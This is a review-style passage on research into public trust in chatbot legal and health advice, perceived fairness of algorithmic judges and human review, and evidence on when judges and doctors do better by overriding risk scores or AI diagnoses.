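Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments on legal advice with 288 people in the UK. They wrote 18 questions, inspired by posts on a Reddit forum, about traffic, planning and property law, and got short answers from GPT-4o and from three lawyers. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on them.

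| Experiment | GPT-4o | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice than on lawyers' advice, by half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the second. When they knew the source, the difference was not significant. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people who saw the word "lawyer" may have felt they ought to trust the advice more, but the evidence that labels changed the difference is weak. Participants who knew they were reading an LLM's advice still rated their willingness to act on it at 7.42 out of 9, showing little of the aversion that AI labels produce in medical experiments.

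In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely each answer was to come from a lawyer. Their average score for telling the sources apart was 0.59, which means that a typical participant would rate a randomly chosen lawyer's answer above a randomly chosen LLM answer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Length alone can't explain why GPT-4o's answers impressed participants, since they averaged 124 words and the lawyers' averaged 170. GPT-4o's answers were also harder to read, scoring 72 on a standard readability index against 57 for the lawyers' (a higher score means harder text). Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. But participants in the medical study found the AI's answers easier to understand, so this explanation would be odd unless people expect good legal advice to sound difficult. Tone is another possible explanation.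 Lawyers tend to hedge, and one of them warned a tenant that "this is a hard argument to make", while LLMs often sound surer than they should. The experiments did not vary complexity or tone separately, so they can't show which mattered.

Schneiders and colleagues also didn't check whether any of the advice was right, so their results show willingness to act but can't show over-reliance. In one of their examples, a homeowner wrote that the council had rejected a planned metal fence and demanded a plain timber one. GPT-4o advised them to comply. The lawyer said that a fence of permitted height needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in an area with special protection. If the lawyer is right, a homeowner who followed GPT-4o's advice may have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

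Schneiders and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 45% of lay people said they would be likely to use an LLM for legal advice. The share was 58% for tenancy law and 25% for civil disputes. The survey measured intentions, not how many people followed the advice or took it to court. People seeking legal advice may also leave out relevant facts, as participants in the medical study did, since most questions put to the GPT-4 legal tool that Sargeant studied included nothing about the user's own situation.

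People who represent themselves in court are especially vulnerable to a chatbot's mistakes because they have no lawyer to check its answer before they act on it. A tenant who defends an eviction alone has to judge whether the law the chatbot cites exists, whether it applies and whether the deadline is right, and the first person to notice an error may be the landlord's lawyer. Even lawyers have failed to notice that a chatbot invented the cases they cited. But many of these tenants can't afford a lawyer, so the fair test is whether they do better with a chatbot than with no help, and none of these experiments compares the two.

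### Why people use chatbots they say they distrust

Americans have become less open to AI in their care, but many still use it. In the Ohio State poll, the share open to it fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, yet 51% had used AI for important health decisions. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a Pew survey, in which 49% used chatbots but only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years.

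Some of this contradiction disappears when we look at individuals. The share of adults in the Ohio State poll who had used AI for health decisions without being open to it could be as low as 9%, if everyone who was open to it had also used it. The share is probably higher, because some people who were open to AI probably hadn't used it this way. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 21% of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited than concerned.

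The survey questions also describe a different situation from the one in which people use chatbots. A patient who objects to AI in their care may be picturing a hospital that replaces their doctor with software. When the same patient asks a chatbot about a rash at midnight, they have chosen to ask, can ignore the reply, and have no doctor available. Their objection is consistent with using the chatbot if they would rather see a doctor but find a chatbot better than no advice.

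Cost and convenience can lead people to rely on a source they don't especially trust. In the June Pew survey, 28% of adults used chatbots to get health information quickly, 22% because it cost little or nothing, and 18% to ask about things they were uncomfortable discussing. Among people in the Gallup survey who had used AI for health in the past month, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care, so poor access to care may increase trust as well as use.

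People also judge a particular answer differently from AI in general. Someone who has read about chatbots making things up may say in a survey that they are wary of them, but a clear reply that mentions their symptoms and contains no obvious mistake doesn't remind them of that worry. In the experiments by Shekar and colleagues, a reply could seem acceptable to participants even when it was inaccurate.

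Experience may not correct this. In the June survey, 47% of people who used chatbots for health information found it very or extremely helpful, and another 48% found it somewhat helpful. Yet participants in the *Nature Medicine* study did no better with a chatbot than without one. Newer models may account for some of the difference, but people can also find an answer helpful because it is quick and reassuring. Most rashes clear up even if the chatbot misdiagnoses them, so the person who asked has no reason to doubt the diagnosis.

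## Being heard by a human or an automated judge

A tenant fighting an eviction wants to win, but she may also want the judge to listen to her before deciding. Procedural fairness is how fair people think the process behind a decision was, apart from whether they won. It matters to courts in practice because the losing side has to accept the ruling. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) draws on earlier research, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which found that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair, and that litigants are more likely to accept a result if they think the procedure was fair.

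People see a procedure as fairer when they can speak and when the decision-maker gives reasons. They want to speak partly because they might change the result, which fits Susskind's view that clients want outcomes. But a chance to speak often makes a procedure seem fairer even when it has little influence on the result, because it shows people that they belong to the community and that their view counts. They also need to feel that someone listened. Reasons matter most to people who lose, because they want to know that the judge considered their arguments without bias.

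### Fuller and Waldron

Lon Fuller argued in a 1978 essay that adjudication is a distinct way of settling disputes because the person affected takes part by "presenting proofs and reasoned arguments". He thought that anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys adjudication. On his view, a judge who has made up his mind before the tenant speaks hasn't adjudicated her case, even if he reaches the right answer. Chen and colleagues point out that if machines can't respond to reasons, an automated judge is a contradiction in terms.

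Jeremy Waldron argues that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having "a view or perspective of their own" on how a rule applies to their situation. Suppose a driver breaks the speed limit to get an injured child to hospital. A hearing lets him argue that the rule shouldn't apply to him, or should apply only in part. An automated judge that never considers this argument fails to respect him, even if a human judge would have imposed the same fine.

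A defender of automated judges can reply that software can pass Fuller's test. If a system would have ruled against the tenant, but rules for her once she uploads a receipt and argues that her notice was too short, her proofs and arguments made a difference. LLMs have improved so much since 2022 that a 2017 test Chen and colleagues cited that year is no longer good evidence about what an automated judge could follow. In that test, a few ungrammatical distractors cut the accuracy of some reading programs from over 75% to 7%.

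Waldron's argument is harder to answer this way, because respect may require someone who respects you, just as care may require someone who cares. The defender can compare an automated judge with real courts instead of ideal ones. A judge with forty evictions to hear in a morning may give each tenant three minutes. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Chen and colleagues quote, thinks we should ask only whether AI judges are "at least as fair as human judges". Bias is also easier to test for in software. Nobody can reliably get a human judge to decide the same case twice with only the defendant's race changed, but a tester can do this with a program thousands of times.

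### Two experiments with robot judges

Chen and colleagues tested whether the public shares these objections. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 American adults, who each read one of three stories in which a 25-year-old called John Smith lost his case. In the first, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens. In the second, he asked for bail after police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he wanted a lighter sentence for manslaughter, having pleaded guilty after a bank teller had a fatal heart attack while he was robbing her.

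The researchers randomly varied three things:

- **Decision-maker.** A human or an algorithm decided the case. In the bail story, for example, participants read that either one could predict the relevant risks very accurately.
- **Hearing.** John either had a hearing or did not. If an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.
- **Interpretability.** Either the decision followed a flowchart, so that anyone could see how much each factor mattered, or it was too complex to describe simply.

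Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points and an interpretable decision by 0.31. The table shows average ratings for each story, calculated from the published regression.

| Case | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 |
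| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 |

The gap was largest for sentencing, but the differences between the three gaps were not statistically significant. People therefore did not clearly object more to an algorithm when ten years in prison were at stake than when a camera was. They rated sentencing by an algorithm as fairer than a refund decision by a human. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, which John had to use to get his refund. Participants may also have had more sympathy for a disappointed customer than for a bank robber.

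The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. The algorithm scored 0.58 points lower on fairness than the human. A hearing added 0.29 points and an interpretable decision added 0.30. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between an algorithm that offered both and a human who offered neither.

Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It doesn't close the gap between a human and an algorithm that follow the same procedure, because a hearing and an interpretable decision improve the human's ratings too. It could still help where human hearings are too expensive. For example, a company that wouldn't pay an arbitrator to hear every complaint about a smudged lens could cheaply let each customer talk to software.

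Chen and colleagues found no evidence that people consider a hearing before a machine meaningless, but people may consider it less meaningful than one before a human judge. A hearing added 0.47 points for a human judge and 0.13 for an algorithm in the first experiment, and 0.36 and 0.23 in the second. Neither difference between human and algorithm was statistically significant, but both were in the direction Fuller would expect.

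### Why people thought the algorithm was less fair

After rating fairness, participants answered questions about accuracy, thoroughness (whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant facts), understanding of John's perspective, and voice (whether John felt he had a good opportunity to argue his case). Chen and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through a particular belief. For example, if the whole gap in fairness ratings came from doubts about accuracy, people who thought the human and the algorithm were equally accurate would also rate them as equally fair.

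| Belief | Share of the fairness gap it explained |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness | 27.3% |
| Understanding | 12.0% |
| Voice | 2.0% |

Participants doubted the algorithm's accuracy despite reading that it was very accurate, much as patients may doubt that a published accuracy figure applies to them. Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy and thoroughness, which they call "hard" factors, matter more than "soft" ones such as feeling heard. They expect the gap to shrink, and perhaps reverse, where people can see that algorithms make better decisions.

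This supports outcome-thinking, since it suggests that people mostly treat a human judge as evidence of a good decision. But the evidence they would need to switch to an automated judge is often unavailable. An arbitrator's ruling on a smudged lens is easy to check. A court can find out whether the defendants it released came back for trial, but not whether the ones it jailed would have come back. For sentencing, there may be no agreed right answer to compare with the algorithm's.

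The analysis is also exploratory and relies on the unverifiable assumption that nothing else influenced both people's beliefs and their fairness ratings. Participants rated fairness first, so some may have decided the algorithm was unfair and then rated its accuracy lower to match. They were also guessing how John felt, and someone who has just lost his own bail hearing may care much more about whether he got to speak.

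It also seems odd to count thoroughness against Fuller, because a judge who considers all the relevant facts has taken in the proofs that the parties presented, which is a large part of what he meant by participation. Together, thoroughness, understanding and voice explain about 41% of the gap, more than accuracy does. The four beliefs leave roughly 30% unexplained, and some of that may come from people who value having a human judge for its own sake.

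### People who prefer the algorithm

Not everyone prefers a human judge, and the preference seems to depend on which humans people have in mind. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) describes a study in which students thought an algorithm would make fairer university admissions decisions than a committee. In another study, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local police force had too few Black officers.

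People who have broken a rule may find this attractive. Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, ran a game for real money in which rule-breakers chose whether a computer or another player would penalise them. Four players in each group of five received 200 points each, which they could keep or contribute to a shared project that paid every contributor half a point for each point in it. The rule was to contribute all 200, and anyone who contributed less had to lose points. The fifth player acted as an observer and imposed the penalty if the rule-breaker had not chosen the computer.

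In one version, the penalties were fixed, so the choice made no difference to the player's score. In another, each violation had a mild and a severe penalty. For example, a player who had contributed 100 points would lose either 95 or 150. The computer picked one at random, while the observer could choose. In a third version, players didn't know what the penalties would be.

Players tended to prefer the computer when they had broken the rule by a lot and were unsure how severe the penalty would be. They may have feared that a human observer would be angry with them, while the computer's coin toss gave them an even chance of the mild penalty. They rated penalties from the two sources as about equally fair, except that a mild penalty seemed fairer when the observer had chosen it.

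The game shows that some people choose an algorithm when they have something to lose, which the John Smith experiments couldn't test. But the stakes were a few euros. The players also couldn't explain themselves to either judge, so the game doesn't show whether they would give up a hearing to avoid an angry human.

Automated punishment might affect obedience through fear as well as fairness. In *Perceptions of Justice* (2025), participants considered punishments for leaving dog mess in the street and for lighting fires in dry areas. Overall, they expected the same punishment to deter people more if AI imposed it than if a judge did, although the difference was not consistent across the two offences. People might therefore obey an automated court that they consider unfair, at least while they expect to be caught.

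### A human who barely looks

Most courts that use algorithms keep a human in charge, so the more practical comparison is between a judge working alone and a judge with software. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach studied decisions about where to send police patrols, which students to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Participants, who didn't know how any case had turned out, thought the process was fairest when an official always did a full analysis alongside the computer's, and least fair when the computer decided alone. They saw little difference between an official who did all the work and one who usually relied on the computer.

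In two experiments reported in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who saw an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. Giving a human the final say eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the human hardly scrutinised the recommendation.

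The Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), an earlier summary of the project, explains that each participant assessed only one kind of court and that the judge's review was either thorough or brief. A participant who read only about a brief review had no thorough one to compare it with. Real defendants are in the same position, since each usually sees one judge.

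A human reviewer closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, possibly because people who have less confidence in judges are less reassured by a judge's signature. This fits the earlier summary, in which Black participants saw a smaller difference between human and robot courts than White participants did.

Chen and colleagues worry that courts could use a human reviewer to make a flawed algorithm look legitimate, which they call "human-washing". Suppose an algorithm wrongly recommends jail for 10 defendants in every 100. A judge who studies each file releases eight of the ten, while a judge who approves recommendations at a glance releases only one. If the public thinks both courts are equally fair, it won't press the second to improve, even though that court wrongly jails nine people and the first jails two. A law that guarantees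 a human decision still allows such cursory review if it doesn't specify how much work the human must do.

People do notice some details of human oversight. In the German experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues, participants were less worried by an AI's suggested diagnosis when the eye doctor had examined the images before seeing the suggestion. A court could similarly have judges write down a provisional view before they open the recommendation. Defendants would find this easier to understand than a claim that the judge's review was "thorough", and auditors would find it easier to check.

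However, defendants can't judge the quality of a review they don't know about. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) report in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* that Californian judges are testing an AI assistant and that people won't know whether it is reviewing their case. Suing the judge is also unlikely to help, because judicial immunity protects judges from lawsuits over their decisions. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) covers a ruling that this immunity applies even to a judge accused of relying entirely on AI.

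### Automated arbitration and small claims in 2026

Automated judging has gone furthest in arbitration, where the parties agree to let someone other than a court decide their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international branch launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no oral hearing (AAA-ICDR, 2025). According to their outline, the system analyses the claims and evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award.

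The system handles only cases that an arbitrator would have decided on paper, so no one loses a hearing. The parties can also comment on its work, since AAA-ICDR describes them as the first level of human oversight. Fuller might object little to this, provided that the arbitrator reads the parties' documents and those documents can change the award.

That second condition conflicts with the reason for using the system. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* reports that AAA-ICDR expects the system to cut case times by 20% to 25% and costs by about 35%. The more carefully the human arbitrator rereads the evidence, the smaller those savings will be. The experiments on human review suggest that the public wouldn't object to a quick read, so arbitrators can't rely on complaints about fairness to learn when they are checking too little.

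Courts may still object to an arbitrator's reliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitrator's award because of overreliance on AI. It also covers how much reliance is too much and how anyone could detect overreliance without obvious mistakes such as invented cases. Detection can be difficult because an award that an arbitrator has checked line by line can look exactly like one the arbitrator has only signed.

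The AAA-ICDR system was still limited to construction disputes in February 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026). The law firm Aceris Law describes plans to extend the system that year to insurance disputes and to disputes between healthcare providers and the organisations that pay them. The firm also notes that assurances about the system's fairness rest mostly on confidence in the institution, not on independent scrutiny.

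The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. Using AI may build trust, as the title suggests, but people who already trust it are also more likely to use it. The association offers an AI arbitrator, so it has an interest in the view that use builds trust.

The best-known example of a robot judge for small claims seems never to have existed. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022, citing a 2019 press report, that Estonia was building a system to decide claims under €7,000. Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it had no such project.

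Automation has made more progress in preparing small claims than in deciding them. In June 2026 a client of Garfield AI, an automated law firm in England, won a court case over an unpaid debt. *AI-tjänst bakom historisk domstolstvist* (Andersen, 2026) explains that ordinary legal help might have cost more than the debt. The software prepared the case, and a barrister presented it because AI can't yet argue in court. *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) reports that no lawyer oversaw the work before trial and that the client paid less than $1,000.

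One win doesn't show how often the software prepares a case well, and a client with a badly prepared claim could lose both the case and the fee. But without the software, this client would have written off the debt instead of getting a hearing before a human judge, with evidence and arguments to present.

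## Individual judgement and the decision to override a system

A judge or doctor who reviews a system's recommendations can protect people from its mistakes only by sometimes overriding it. But overriding a correct recommendation creates a new mistake. Some researchers think this happens so often that professionals would usually do better to follow the system.

The argument for deferring to a system has three premises. The first is that people should use whichever source is right more often. The second is that, in some kinds of case, the system is right more often than the professional. The third is that the professional can't identify the system's errors well enough to improve on it. If all three hold for a kind of case, the professional should follow the system even when it seems wrong. The third premise is needed because a professional who is less accurate than the system overall could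 still be good at spotting the few cases where it fails.

### Meehl's formulas and the broken leg

The argument goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl. His 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the facts in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula does. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that had used both methods to predict the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the professional.

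One reason a formula can do better than a judge is that it treats the same facts the same way every time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges and risk scores, including a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues. In that study's simulations, an algorithm trained to predict misconduct could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%. A second model, trained only to predict the judges' decisions, also did better than the judges at reducing misconduct, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently than they did.

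Meehl accepted that professionals should sometimes ignore the formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. It is now better to bet that he will stay at home. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, but this one fact outweighs everything the formula does include.

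Professionals may see "broken legs", facts that justify overriding a system, where there are none. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful facts that an algorithm never receives, such as a gang tattoo, from noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. A judge who detains someone for seeming shifty may feel just as well informed as one who has noticed the tattoo.

Group figures can guide a decision about one person. If one surgeon loses 1 patient in 100 and another loses 10 in 100 similar patients, someone who will have the operation only once still has good reason to choose the first. Professionals, like patients who worry about uniqueness neglect, object that a formula describes groups while they have to decide about an individual. But a professional who departs from the group figure needs a fact that makes this person different from the group, such as a broken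 leg.

### When overriding helps

Overriding improves accuracy only if the professional is right more often than the system on the cases they override:

accuracy with overrides = system's accuracy + share of cases overridden × (professional's accuracy on those cases − system's accuracy on those cases)

The professional's accuracy on all the other cases makes no difference, because there the system's answer stands.

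Suppose a system recommends release or detention in 1,000 bail cases and is right in 900 of them. A judge overrides it 100 times. Because there are only two options, each override either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a right one with a wrong decision.

| Overrides | Errors corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Cases right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 900 |
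| 100 poor overrides | 30 | 70 | 860 |
| 100 good overrides | 60 | 40 | 920 |

The judge who makes the poor overrides has some skill. This judge's 100 overrides catch 30 of the system's errors, while 100 cases picked at random would include only about 10. But the overrides make the results worse overall, because at least half of the overridden recommendations must be wrong for the judge to avoid doing net harm.

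Improving on a system by overriding it gets harder as the system becomes more accurate. Suppose a system is right in 990 of 1,000 cases. A judge who overrides it 100 times and catches all ten errors also reverses 90 correct decisions, which lowers the number of correct decisions to 910. A professional can still improve on a very accurate system, but only by overriding it rarely.

When there are more than two possible answers, a doctor may correctly reject the system's diagnosis but replace it with another wrong one. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. A doctor who orders scans for 20 patients against the system's advice and finds one cancer was wrong about the other 19, but may still have been right to order the scans.

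### How often judges depart from risk scores

American courts are a good place to test the argument because many judges see a risk score but are free to ignore it. These scores are much less accurate than the system in the example. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools for pretrial decisions. Given one defendant who later missed court or reoffended and one who did neither, the tools would rank the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

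Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied two states that adopted risk scores to jail fewer people. One was Kentucky, which in 2011 made a score mandatory in bail decisions and told judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without a money bond unless they had reason not to. The median judge followed this default for only 37% of these defendants and overrode it for the rest. If judges had always followed it, the release rate for this group would have risen by 37 percentage points. Instead it rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it fell below its starting level.

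In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide score to identify low-risk, non-violent offenders who could avoid prison or serve a lighter punishment. The median judge granted one of these alternatives to about 40% of the offenders recommended for one. The share of eligible offenders who received one fell from 34% to 33%.

The Virginia judges took the score into account. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared otherwise very similar offenders just on either side of the cutoff for a recommendation of leniency. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, so total sentence length hardly changed. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to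 use the score less over time.

Judges may also follow a score for reasons other than its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. A judge who follows a recommendation to release a defendant can cite it if the defendant then commits a crime. The recommendation may therefore affect how much blame the judge faces for a mistake, as well as the judge's beliefs about the defendant.

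### Whether the judges' overrides were any good

High override rates don't show whether judges can identify a score's errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests this more directly, using bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. It measures misconduct before trial, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

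Strict judges usually see less misconduct than lenient ones because they release fewer defendants. To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges had released people much like those whom strict judges had jailed.

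On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, but that is only about six people, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the number of judges in the study at 62.

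The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does little to predict risk, and too little to aggravating factors that predict it better. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. Some judges do find good reasons to override the algorithm, then, but most of the judges in this city didn't.

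Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a report for the research organisation RAND, also suggest that many overrides achieve little. Judges who usually followed release recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, yet reoffending was no higher among the defendants they handled. Judges often overrode the score because they gave criminal history or the seriousness of the charge more weight than the score did. These scores already include criminal history, so a judge who overrides one because of it is usually counting it twice.

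### The Dane County trial

The second premise also seems to fail in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age and criminal record. A set formula turned the score into a recommendation either to release the defendant on a signature or to require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of them, chosen at random.

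When the judge saw the system's recommendation, the decision differed from it in 232 of 948 cases (24%). In the other 943 cases, where the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it 284 times (30%). Most of the apparent compliance was therefore agreement that would have happened anyway, and seeing the recommendation changed a net of only about six decisions in every hundred.

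Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as a mistake if a defendant released on a signature then missed court or offended, or if a defendant required to post cash bail would have done neither without it. Showing the judge the system's recommendation made no significant difference to the rate of mistakes. The judge in this court had good reason not to defer, since always following the system would have led to more mistakes than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often.

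The Dane County result seems to contradict the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm, but the two studies involved different tools and courts and made different comparisons. A bail recommendation combines a ranking of defendants by risk with a policy about how much risk to accept. If Dane County's policy was too strict, its recommendations would have produced many needless demands for bail even if the score ranked people well. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only the ranking. A court with a useful score but bad recommendations could therefore fix the policy and keep the score.

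### Doctors, AI and the two together

Medical trials can compare the doctor alone, the AI alone, and the doctor with the AI. If doctors were good at spotting the AI's errors, the combination should beat the AI alone.

In a trial from late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their normal resources. GPT-4 barely helped them, although it did far better by itself. The obvious explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to use it well.

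Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested that explanation in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), using the same cases and scoring with 70 doctors between December 2024 and January 2025. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the doctor's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis first, and others wrote down their own answers before seeing it. The table gives median scores for the earlier trial and averages for the later one.

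| Trial | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | – | 85% | 87% |

The redesigned version helped doctors much more. Among doctors who answered before consulting the AI, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12. The AI alone still scored higher than doctors using it, but the difference was not statistically significant and the AI's own score came from only 30 responses, so the two probably did about equally well.

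Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, reached a similar result with spoken consultations. In spring 2025, 13 family doctors in Spain talked to simulated patients with difficult conditions. In some consultations, an assistant running on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their performance with the assistant did not differ significantly from the assistant's own.

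The published counts make it possible to apply the override condition. In the 140 consultations with the assistant, its main suggestion was right 89 times and the doctor's first diagnosis 79 times. The two differed in 38 consultations. The counts imply that the doctor was right in 6 of these, the assistant in 16, and neither in 16. The doctors therefore didn't adopt 22 wrong suggestions, perhaps because they noticed something wrong, but they usually had no better answer. These numbers are small. The doctors also never recorded an answer before seeing the assistant's, so some of the 38 differences may not have been deliberate overrides.

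Other research is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which most departures from treatment guidelines had no measurable justification and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Kellogg Insight's *Will AI Eventually Replace Doctors?* (2023) describes a test in which two experienced radiologists who used an AI program to look for hip fractures did better than the program alone. It also mentions breast cancer research in which doctors guided by AI were less accurate than the AI. Doctors may be able to spot a program's errors on some kinds of scan but not others, so a hospital would need to check this for each task.

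The language models in these trials are old. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) has since tested much newer ones, such as GPT-5.6-Sol, on second opinions about difficult cases, but did not compare them with doctors working on the same cases. Better models make the second premise easier to defend and leave doctors with fewer errors to catch. Doctors who override a newer model as often as they overrode GPT-4 would need to be much better at choosing when to do it.

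### Facts the system never received

These trials may understate the value of doctors' judgement, because they give doctors little information that the AI lacks. In the written cases, both read the same text. A doctor in a clinic may also notice that a patient is short of breath after crossing the room, or remember that he plays down every symptom. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which AI predictions improved radiologists' decisions on average only when contextual information was included as well. They also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more about when a guideline doesn't fit.

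Meehl's formula had no input for a broken leg, but a doctor can tell an LLM about one, and so test a reason for overriding the model before acting on it. If the model then changes its answer, the doctor no longer needs to override it. If it doesn't, the fact may matter less than the doctor thought, or the model may have processed it incorrectly.

An AI's second opinion may be less independent if the doctor shares a diagnosis first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctors' diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when doctors gave it their answers first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The researchers had told the model to disregard the doctors' answers, but these still seem to have influenced it. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore give the model the facts and withhold the diagnosis until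 it has answered.

A doctor may override a system because a patient looks very ill, without being able to say why. That impression could come from years of experience or from tiredness. A hospital could find out which by asking doctors to record each such override and then following up the patients. It could reasonably give more freedom to doctors whose overrides turned out well, though each doctor would need to make many of them before the hospital could tell skill from luck.

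### Choices that depend on the patient's values

People sometimes override a system without disputing its predictions. Suppose a program recommends an operation for a man of 78, correctly predicting that it would improve his chance of living another five years but carry a high risk of incontinence. He would accept a shorter life to avoid incontinence. His doctor can accept both predictions and still reject the recommendation, because the patient doesn't share its assumption about how much incontinence matters.

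The override condition doesn't apply here in its usual form, because past outcomes can't show what this patient wants. David Dranove, an economist quoted by Kellogg Insight, suggests that doctors may be better at finding out how much a disease affects someone's quality of life. This supports deferring to the patient more than to the doctor. A doctor who assumes that every 78-year-old man would refuse the operation is also making a prediction, probably a less reliable one than the patient's own answer.

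### A score that answers a narrower question

A risk score used at sentencing estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, but a judge also has to consider how serious the crime was and how much the person is to blame. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score but not to let it determine the sentence.

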